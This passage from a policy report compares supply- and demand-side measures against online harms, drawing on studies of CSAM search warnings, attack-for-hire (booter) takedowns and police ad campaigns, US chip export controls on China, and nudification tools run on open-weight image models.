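However, Umbach and colleagues cite research in which most self-reported offenders said they first came across CSAM by accident on the open web. A warning at that point might prevent years of later offending, an effect that a study of single sessions would not detect.

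Fewer viewers might also mean fewer children approached by adults. Safe Online reports that 37 per cent of about 25,000 respondents to a Protect Children survey said they had sought contact with a child. These respondents may not be typical, and their answers don't show that viewing CSAM caused them to seek it. Less viewing could plausibly lead to fewer victims, but none of the warning studies tested this.

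### Acting on the images and the money

Technology companies spent years on the supply of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before they paid much attention to demand. Their main tool is hash matching. Once an analyst has confirmed that an image is illegal, software turns it into a hash, a string of characters that identifies it. Companies can then check the files on their services against a shared list of hashes, and remove and report any match.

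Hash matching does well on the misuse-use trade-off, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to post a known image of abuse. Its main limit is that it detects only images already identified as abuse. It also cannot check messages that encryption hides from the company carrying them.

The number of reports is a poor measure of success because a higher total can mean either more crime or better detection. The American clearinghouse received more than 20 million reports in 2024, but Umbach and colleagues warn that this count includes duplicates and false alarms and misses material hidden by encryption or anonymity.

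Hotlines also ask web hosts to take down pages that contain CSAM. Removal helps victims even if it has no effect on demand, because it makes the record of their abuse harder to find. But it doesn't delete copies that people have already saved, so hosts may have to remove the same image many times.

Commercial websites are more exposed because they need a way to get paid. In 2006 American banks, card networks and internet companies formed a financial coalition with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. When investigators found a site selling CSAM, they traced the account that received the money and had the payment company close it. A few card networks handle most online card payments, so the sellers could not easily replace them.

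Coalition members later reported that card payments for CSAM had become much rarer. Nobody knows how much of that decline the coalition caused, since free exchange was growing in the same period and some sellers moved to other forms of payment. The coalition had no leverage over people who swapped files without paying. It therefore succeeded against only one business model, and we can infer little from that about the total amount of CSAM in circulation.

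### Where users and sellers go

Displacement has been part of the legal argument from the start. Ohio justified its possession law partly by claiming that the crackdown on distributors had driven the trade underground. Such displacement is a reason to act on buyers as well as sellers, but buyers can also move to channels that are harder to police.

None of the warning studies measured how many people looked for child sexual abuse material elsewhere after seeing a warning. On Pornhub, some people who saw the warning turned to legal pornography, some ended their session and some left the site. Umbach and colleagues point out that a person who gives up after a warning looks the same in Google's records as one who closes Google and opens a dark-web browser.

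On the search engine in the dark-web study, searches for CSAM fell by 57.7 per cent between 2017 and 2024 while total searches doubled, so the CSAM share of all searches fell by nearly four-fifths. This may reflect deterrence, but the engine also filters out CSAM sites and blocks searches for CSAM, which gives determined users a reason to search elsewhere.

Research on other crimes suggests that displacement is common but far from inevitable. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier, and found displacement in about a quarter of the cases they examined. About as often, crime also fell nearby. Most of the measures applied to physical places, such as car parks and housing estates. Moving to another website takes less effort than moving to another town, so displacement may well be more common online, especially among committed offenders.

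A better test would show warnings to a random selection of users and follow both warned and unwarned users across several services for months. Privacy protections make that difficult. Google's researchers could use detailed search records for only 90 days, and the dark-web search engine keeps no data that could be used to recognise returning users.

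## Sellers or buyers: what worked against attack-for-hire websites

The CSAM studies counted searches and clicks, which measure harm only indirectly. Researchers can measure harm more directly for attack-for-hire websites, often called booters. For a few dollars, these sites launch a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Police have acted against both the sellers and their customers, and researchers have used the same attack counts to judge both approaches.

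### Cheap attacks and inexperienced customers

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical price of a month of attacks at $10 to $20. That buys enough traffic to disconnect a household or a website without specialist protection, usually for a few minutes at a time. Many customers are gamers trying to knock an opponent out of a match, and some are teenagers disrupting online exams. Running such a service or paying for an attack is illegal in most countries. But operators often claim to sell legitimate tests of a network's strength, and many customers have believed they were acting legally.

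Few customers take precautions. When police seized dozens of these sites in December 2022, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, hosted the notice shown to visitors and logged 2.7 million visits. Only about 2 per cent of the visits came through a public proxy, which hides a visitor's IP address. Three quarters of the visitors went to one of the seized sites, so many may not have known where else to go.

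### Counting the attacks

Collier and colleagues used data from a network of decoy computers and from the sellers themselves. Attackers mistake the decoys for machines they can exploit, and the decoys record the address of each intended victim. Most sellers display a running total of attacks to impress customers. A seller could invent these numbers, but statistical tests found no sign of that at the ten busiest sites, and the totals fell in the same periods as the counts from the decoys.

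The researchers then fitted a regression model to the decoys' weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019. The model allowed for the rise in attacks during school holidays and for steady growth of about 1 per cent a week, or roughly two thirds a year. They found five periods when attacks stayed well below the model's prediction, each of which matched a police action, a court case or the closure of a marketplace. For the largest police operation, the coefficient was −0.393, which means there were about 32 per cent fewer attacks than expected (*e* to the power −0.393 is about 0.68).

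Collier and colleagues first identified falls in attacks and then looked for causes, so a chance dip near a police operation could look like a success. They acknowledge that unknown factors may have caused some of the falls. Differences between countries make chance a less likely explanation. After the largest operation, for example, attacks on American targets fell by about half, while attacks on French targets hardly changed. French customers may have used separate French-language services.

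### Seizing the websites

In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 web addresses used by attack-for-hire services and announced the arrest of three operators. Attacks stayed 27 to 37 per cent below the expected level for ten weeks. The seizures closed two of the three largest services, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market. Attacks began growing again in March 2019, when one of the closed services returned under a similar name.

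Another seller recovered much faster. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that one seized site already had a spare address, registered six months earlier. Three days after the seizure, the spare address was among the million most popular on the web.

Taking down a single service, even the largest, achieved less. After police took down the largest one in April 2018, attacks fell by 21 per cent for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

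Vu and colleagues studied a bigger campaign. In December 2022 the FBI seized the addresses of 48 services, about half of those then operating. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent but recovered within about six weeks. Twenty-five of the seized services came back, half of them within 19 hours. The returning sites had 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than before, even though most kept nearly the same name. But the FBI had not seized the two largest services, and new small sites replaced much of the lost capacity.

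A second wave in May 2023 hit 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, typically within two days, and the researchers found no significant effect on attacks. The median time sellers took to get a site back online after registering a new address also fell from eight hours to two.

The table multiplies the size of each fall by its length to show roughly how many weeks' worth of attacks it removed.

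| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its attack-for-hire section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing of a British seller, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Largest service taken down, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of an attack program's co-author, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
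| 15 addresses seized, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| 48 services seized, December 2022 | 20–40% | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 2.4 |
| 11 services seized, May 2023 | None detected | – | – |

Even the largest reduction amounted to less than a month's worth of attacks. It followed the closure of a hacking forum section where sellers advertised and customers compared services. The closure made the services harder to find, but other events may have contributed to the fall. In December 2016, in the middle of those 13 weeks, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and cautioned 101 in an operation against customers, and nobody can say how much of the fall came from the closure and how much from the arrests.

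The figure for December 2022 may also be too high. Two of the four datasets that Vu and colleagues used showed a significant fall around Christmas 2021 too, when there had been no seizures. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

### Prosecutions and payments

Court cases had no consistent effect. The two sentencings in the table preceded falls in attacks, but others did not. In April 2017, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old seller to two years in custody, and no significant fall followed. The seller sentenced that December received only a suspended sentence, yet attacks then fell by about a quarter. The contrast fits the view that the severity of punishment matters less than its likelihood.

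The 40 per cent fall in October 2018 is hard to interpret because other events were disrupting the market at the time. The fall also lasted almost until the FBI's December operation, so attacks may already have been below their usual trend when the FBI acted. The sellers' own totals dropped sharply straight after the seizures, which is better evidence that the seizures had an effect.

Payment companies can put pressure on sellers without finding or arresting them. PayPal closed accounts linked to attack-for-hire services, and the sellers lost revenue even though they began to accept Bitcoin. At one large service, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues.

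Some of the other 89 per cent may have found another seller who still took PayPal, and the service probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. But the result suggests that a small inconvenience can put off many casual customers. Most of these services now take cryptocurrency, so payment companies can do less to disrupt them, although new customers still have to work out how to pay with it.

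### Warning would-be customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts aimed at young people in the UK who searched for attack services. The adverts warned that such attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, using an index that set both countries to 100 in June 2016.

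| Slope of the trend | 2017, before the adverts | During the adverts |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Growth stopped in the UK while it sped up in the US. If the UK slope had risen by the same proportion as the US slope, it would have reached about 4.1. The researchers think the adverts mainly kept new customers out, because most of the earlier growth seemed to come from newcomers. Attacks on UK targets began to rise again a couple of months after the adverts ended.

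The comparison is limited because it covers only one campaign in one country. The adverts also began within days of the British sentencing in December 2017. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, point out that the National Crime Agency was visiting potential offenders at home and running workshops for them in the same period.

Moneva and Leukfeldt tested whether the result held elsewhere. They used the same network of decoys to study seven campaigns in 2021 and 2022 in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They compared these countries with six European countries that had no adverts: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. They used the same method as the study of Google's CSAM warnings.

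| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, early 2021 | +6% | No |
| Netherlands, autumn 2021 | +30% | Yes |
| Denmark, winter 2021–22 | −27% | No |
| Finland, winter 2021–22 | +14% | No |
| Norway, winter 2021–22 | −7% | No |
| Portugal, winter 2021–22 | −36% | Yes |
| Sweden, winter 2021–22 | +3% | No |

A police warning seems unlikely to increase attacks by 30 per cent, so something else probably happened in the Netherlands that autumn. Something else could also explain the fall in Portugal, especially since a week-by-week version of the analysis gave a much less clear result there. Across seven independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30 per cent.

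### Why the results differ

The British result may have been partly luck, or the home visits may have caused much of it. Moneva and Leukfeldt consider both possibilities. A home visit shows a teenager that the police can identify him, which an advert cannot do.

The campaigns also differed. All the British adverts warned about the law, while some later ones appealed to users' consideration for other gamers. The winter campaign also covered other kinds of hacking, and Google ended the Norwegian adverts early over an alleged breach of its rules.

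Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Collier and colleagues measured growth in attacks, whereas Moneva and Leukfeldt's main estimates compare average levels. A campaign that keeps newcomers out would slow growth first and might take months to lower the average. Moneva and Leukfeldt also looked at trends, and found that attacks grew no faster during the campaigns than before and began to decline in several countries. This only weakly supports the British finding, because they did not formally test the change in trend against the comparison countries.

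The later study could also have missed a real effect. Its estimates were so imprecise that even a 27 per cent fall in Denmark was not statistically significant. Its decoys also count all attacks on victims in a country, including those from abroad by people whom that country's adverts don't reach. In leaked records from one service, about 48 per cent of the attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. If that is typical, persuading a fifth of Dutch customers to stop would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about 10 per cent, too little for this method to detect.

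But the same reasoning makes the British result harder to believe. If half the attacks on British targets came from abroad and kept growing, attacks from within the UK would have had to fall for the total to stay flat. Adverts costing a few thousand pounds may have helped, but they probably did not stop the growth on their own.

### Decoys and letters

Before the December 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency also tried to reach customers by setting up fake attack-for-hire sites that warned people when they tried to register. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded after about a week. They may have had a more lasting effect on trust. Forum users began warning one another about police traps, and Vu and colleagues found that the belief that these services were legal or ignored by police had become much less common than five years earlier. The researchers could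 not separate the effect of the fake sites from that of the seizures and arrests.

In April 2026, police in 21 countries went much further, sending more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to identified customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). They also took down 53 web addresses and made four arrests. A letter to a named customer is more like a home visit than an advert, so it may deter more people. But because the police acted against buyers and sellers in the same week, researchers will again struggle to separate the effects of the two.

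### Novices and sellers who can rebuild

Seizures, payment problems and warnings probably all work best on customers who know of only one site, pay in the easiest way and have not thought much about the law. Even a minor obstacle may be enough to stop them. Many people who misuse AI probably also depend on a ready-made service and could not build a substitute.

Sellers are harder to stop than buyers because they can easily replace what they lose. Police may spend months preparing a seizure that a seller can undo in an afternoon by setting up a new web address. Greig (2026) reported in The Record that the US Justice Department had just seized a service that had already lost an address in 2022. Sellers of AI tools built on open-weight models could rebuild in a similar way, since seizing a website does not remove their copies of the model.

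Repeated seizures might keep attacks down for longer. If each operation reduced attacks for ten weeks, police would need about five a year, but the failure of the second wave suggests that later operations may achieve less. Vu and colleagues think a short disruption can still be worthwhile if police time it for school holidays, when attacks peak. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the Cambridge researchers, argues that reducing the users of these services to committed criminals would be a success.

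As with CSAM, how much that would reduce the damage depends on who causes most of it. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a security company's finding that attacks on European organisations fell by 42 per cent in the first half of 2026, while the most powerful attacks reached new highs. More than half of that period came before the April letters, so the fall is poor evidence that the letters worked. But the finding shows that the number of attacks can drop sharply while the worst ones become more severe.

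## Can suppliers deny a determined state? Evidence from chip export controls

Advanced AI chips should be one of the best cases for a supply-side lever, because a country that loses its supplier may need more than a decade to build a replacement, while a seller of attack-for-hire services can replace a seized web address in an afternoon. The United States has been testing this lever on China through export controls since October 2022. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are mainly about AI rather than chips. But China can respond to them with a large state budget, its own chip industry and its own laws.

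### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, uses five kinds of control:

- **Performance limits** determine which chips need a licence. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.
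- **Licences** let the bureau judge individual sales. It considers some applications case by case and others with a presumption of denial, which means it will normally refuse.
- **Lists of barred buyers** name organisations that nobody may supply without a licence. The Chinese technology company Huawei has been on one since 2019.
- **End-use rules** require a licence for an otherwise legal sale if the supplier knows that the buyer will use the chips in a certain way.
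- **Controls on chip-making** keep the most advanced lithography machines, and the fast memory that AI chips need, out of China.

The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they bind the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as well as Nvidia.

All five restrict suppliers in order to reach one buyer, China, and none reduces its demand for computing power. The threat of punishment also does little to deter the final buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. American prosecutors can mostly reach only the people who handle the chips on the way there.

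### Four years of changes

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts chips that exceed limits on both speed and networking bandwidth |
| October 2023 | The US tightens the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
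| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the much faster H200 for a 25 per cent fee |
| January 2026 | The US starts to review H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China, and the US restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies |

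The first version of the rules was easy to satisfy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that Nvidia kept the speed of its best chips, slowed the connections between them and sold the result legally as the A800 and H800. Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of these chips in a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model that drew worldwide attention. After the bureau restricted these chips too, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power but runs trained models well.

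The Trump administration's reversal on the H200 had a commercial motive as well as a security one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But in July 2026 he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries under China's own import licences came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

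By then, Beijing was the main obstacle because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, even though they were short of computing power. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then announced that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

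### The rules in force in December 2026

The bureau still reviews applications to sell China the H200 and weaker chips case by case. According to JD Supra, the chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's B200, a newer chip about two and a half times as fast as the H100. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says the presumption of denial still applies to the same chips if they come from a third country.

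A rule that took effect on 19 November covers chips that never enter China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP, the power of about 750 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The same limit applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

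The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The bureau may still revise the rule after public comments close in January.

### Where China gets its computing power

ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute available to Chinese organisations by early 2026. It measured each chip in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed.

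| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the needs of Chinese models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Without the legal imports, the total would be about 2.4 million, assuming buyers had not replaced them from another source.

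Legal sales could matter more than this suggests. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong would add more computing power than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count, increasing China's total by about a fifth.

China has a small share of the world's compute on any of these measures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. ChinaTalk's total for China, excluding the rented chips, is about 9 per cent of the world's supply. Neither figure shows how much the controls contributed to China's small share, since American companies also spend far more on data centres than Chinese companies do.

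### How many chips do smugglers deliver?

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts from 12 alleged cases totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles, which gives about 700,000.

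Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggled chips. If they had confirmed that 200,000 smuggled chips reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at the higher rate and 2 million at the lower one.

Two cases also make up nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, although in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. The other rests on press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Any missing chips may not be in China.

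Two other estimates are close to Epoch AI's, but they support it less than they would if the three were independent. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used that figure as its starting point, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the method. The Supermicro case alone also raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

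Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At about 1.25 kilowatts each, that would be 1.2 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range, though the paper's total may include chips from 2026. The paper acknowledges that countries' trade figures never match exactly and that the data include ordinary servers that can legally be sold to China.

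Smuggling also grew when legal supply shrank. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China illegally in the few months after the US restricted the H20. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A company that pays double gets half as much compute from the same budget, so smuggling weakens the controls but does not cancel them.

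Prices rose further in late 2026. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. Higher prices suggest short supply, although growing demand would also have raised them.

### Prosecutions and the Senate hearing

If a few large operations move most of the chips, each successful prosecution could matter far more than the arrest of one drug dealer among thousands. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several such operations may reduce the flow, but it has no figures yet. Prosecutors also work slowly and can bring charges long after the chips have arrived in China, which has no reason to send them back.

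On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He maintained that the company had obeyed the export rules.

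In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has developed software to help detect smuggling and created a board committee to oversee export controls.

Senators from both parties questioned whether Nvidia had done enough. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that some raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board members, and that the committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Huang's testimony makes it hard to deny that smuggling happens, but it does not settle whether the total smuggled is nearer 300,000 or 1.6 million.

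A supplier's incentives are part of the problem. Nvidia earns money when it sells a chip, whoever ends up with it, while the public bears the harm from a diverted chip.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent remote access to chips that it could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that renting became China's largest source of compute.

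Cloud rental is also the most uncertain of Chinese companies' sources of computing power. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers, and ChinaTalk still wants the government to adopt that proposal.

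ChinaTalk doubts that China can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of delays over long-distance connections. That seems wrong, or at least overstated, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside a data centre. The distance to the customer matters much less.

The November rule makes export requirements depend on who the cloud customer is. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it just by dividing the work among them. It also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later rents to Chinese companies. But the test is where the customer has its headquarters, regardless of what it plans to do, so a Chinese drug company would trigger the same requirement as a Chinese weapons laboratory.

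Before the new rule, Nvidia had already set a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota for partners that rent out its chips, according to Downing. Suppliers reacted quickly to the rule. Nanos and colleagues relayed reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four countries in South-East Asia, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. These reactions suggest that the rule will reduce Chinese access, but they also affect customers in those countries with no connection to China.

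The rule could also leave the United States with less control over the remaining compute if companies that lose rented compute turn to smugglers, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer but nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled chip.

### Can China make its own?

In a separate report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 it made in 2025. Their combined computing power equals that of about 880,000 H100s, almost as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. But Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

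Controls on memory and machines explain much of this gap. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

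The restrictions on lithography machines will probably last longer. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030. Until then, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, will be able to fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has only half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, though Huawei can partly compensate by connecting more chips together.

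An unexpected advance in memory could prove these forecasts wrong, but they rest on physical production limits, which are easier to estimate than smuggling. They suggest that controls on the means of making chips have held better than controls on the chips themselves. A smuggler can move a server, but a working chip factory needs many kinds of specialised equipment, spare parts and years of experience.

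### A small gap between models

The best publicly available Chinese models are only months behind their American counterparts. That gap is much smaller than one would expect from the difference in computing power, though leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models.

One reason is that a developer needs enough compute for its own model, not a large share of the world's total. Researchers also publish many of their methods, and later developers can avoid experiments that have already failed. A chip shortage may do more to limit how many experiments China's developers can run and how many customers they can serve, which the gap between the best models doesn't measure.

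### Buying time or speeding up substitutes?

Supporters of the controls emphasise scale. David Feith of the Hudson Institute argues that frontier AI increasingly benefits from vast quantities of compute, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much compute as the United States in 2026. McGuire concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should remain.

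Critics reply that denying American chips to China creates a protected market for Chinese ones. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Huawei's founder wants China to be more than 70 per cent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* warns against dismissing that goal. Critics also say that scarcity forces Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which they can keep using after they get more chips.

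Huawei's growth alone cannot settle the argument, because both sides can explain it. The argument depends on whether Huawei would have grown more slowly if Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's best chips. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing restricted imports and continued to promote Chinese chips, which suggests that selling American chips does not stop substitution. Earlier controls may still have encouraged substitution, since by 2026 China had seen several reversals in US policy and had good reason to expect another.

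The supporters' case would be stronger if Huawei's share of world output stayed below 5 per cent and American developers pulled further ahead as training runs grew. Long waits for compute at Chinese companies would also strengthen it, if foreign restrictions rather than Beijing's own import policy caused them.

The critics' case would be stronger if Chinese factories overcame the memory shortage well before 2028, or if Chinese companies chose domestic chips when they were free to buy better American ones. Evidence about efficient methods would be harder to interpret, because American developers can copy a published method and run it on more chips. Greater efficiency therefore helps China catch up only if it matters more than scale or if Americans fail to adopt it.

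On present evidence, the controls have limited how much compute China can use and made much of it more expensive. They have not stopped China from building strong models. Nobody knows how many months the controls have delayed China, because nobody can observe what it would have built without them.

### Slowing a rival is different from preventing misuse

A limit on total compute can slow a rival without preventing any particular misuse. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit numbers. Those chips would provide about 1 per cent of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has.

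Chip controls could therefore work as intended and still leave China able to train a dangerous model. They can reduce how many such models it trains, how large the biggest one is and how many copies it runs at once. Those limits matter for concerns about military power or a race to build the most capable AI, but much less for the risk that one model could help someone design a pathogen, and hardly at all for voice cloning.

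The two aims should also be judged differently. A policy to slow China succeeds if it delays the country's most advanced systems, even if it prevents no crimes. Preventing a particular misuse requires keeping the capability from everyone likely to misuse it, including people outside China who could download a Chinese open-weight model.

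## What can be controlled once a model can be copied? The case of nudification tools

A developer that has released an open-weight model cannot recall the copies or stop people from making more. Users can also switch off some safeguards and undo others with further training.

Because models can be copied, partial enforcement is much less useful against them than against drugs. Police who seize 95 per cent of a drug shipment leave sellers with only 5 per cent to sell, but if regulators persuade 950 of 1,000 websites to delete a harmful model, the other 50 can still supply everyone who wants it, although it takes more effort to find. The maker of an early nudification app withdrew it in 2019 within days of a public outcry, but copies kept circulating.

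Supply-side levers therefore have to apply before a developer publishes the weights, or target the businesses that turn a model into an easy-to-use service. Nudification tools are a good test of both approaches. In *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that these tools typically run on general-purpose image models that anyone can download.

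### What a developer can do before release

A developer can remove sexual images from the training data, since a model trained on few images of naked bodies generates them badly. In 2022 Stability AI filtered such images out of the data for a new version of its open-weight image model. Many users complained and kept using the old version, and the company loosened the filter within weeks. Filtering is likely to work best for capabilities that no earlier open model has.

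A model trained without illegal images may still be able to produce CSAM, because models combine what they learn from different lawful images. Testing can reveal this, but a tester who makes a model produce CSAM may be breaking the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans nudification tools, exempts legitimate testing where national law allows it. Testers also need to retrain the model themselves, because a model that refuses a request at release may comply after someone alters it.

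The remaining option is to keep the weights private, either permanently or for some months. That does not help if the developer's own safeguards are weak. Elon Musk's company xAI runs its chatbot, Grok, on its servers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. But xAI restricted Grok within days, which no developer can do with a model that people have downloaded.

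### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The EU's ban made the disagreement about open-weight models more urgent. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, wanted the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, because existing rules apply only after someone has made an image and the victim has found it. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, adds that removing images from websites cannot stop people making more with tools on their own computers.

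Sites that host models have done little to fill the gap. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3 per cent of the tools had any moderation.

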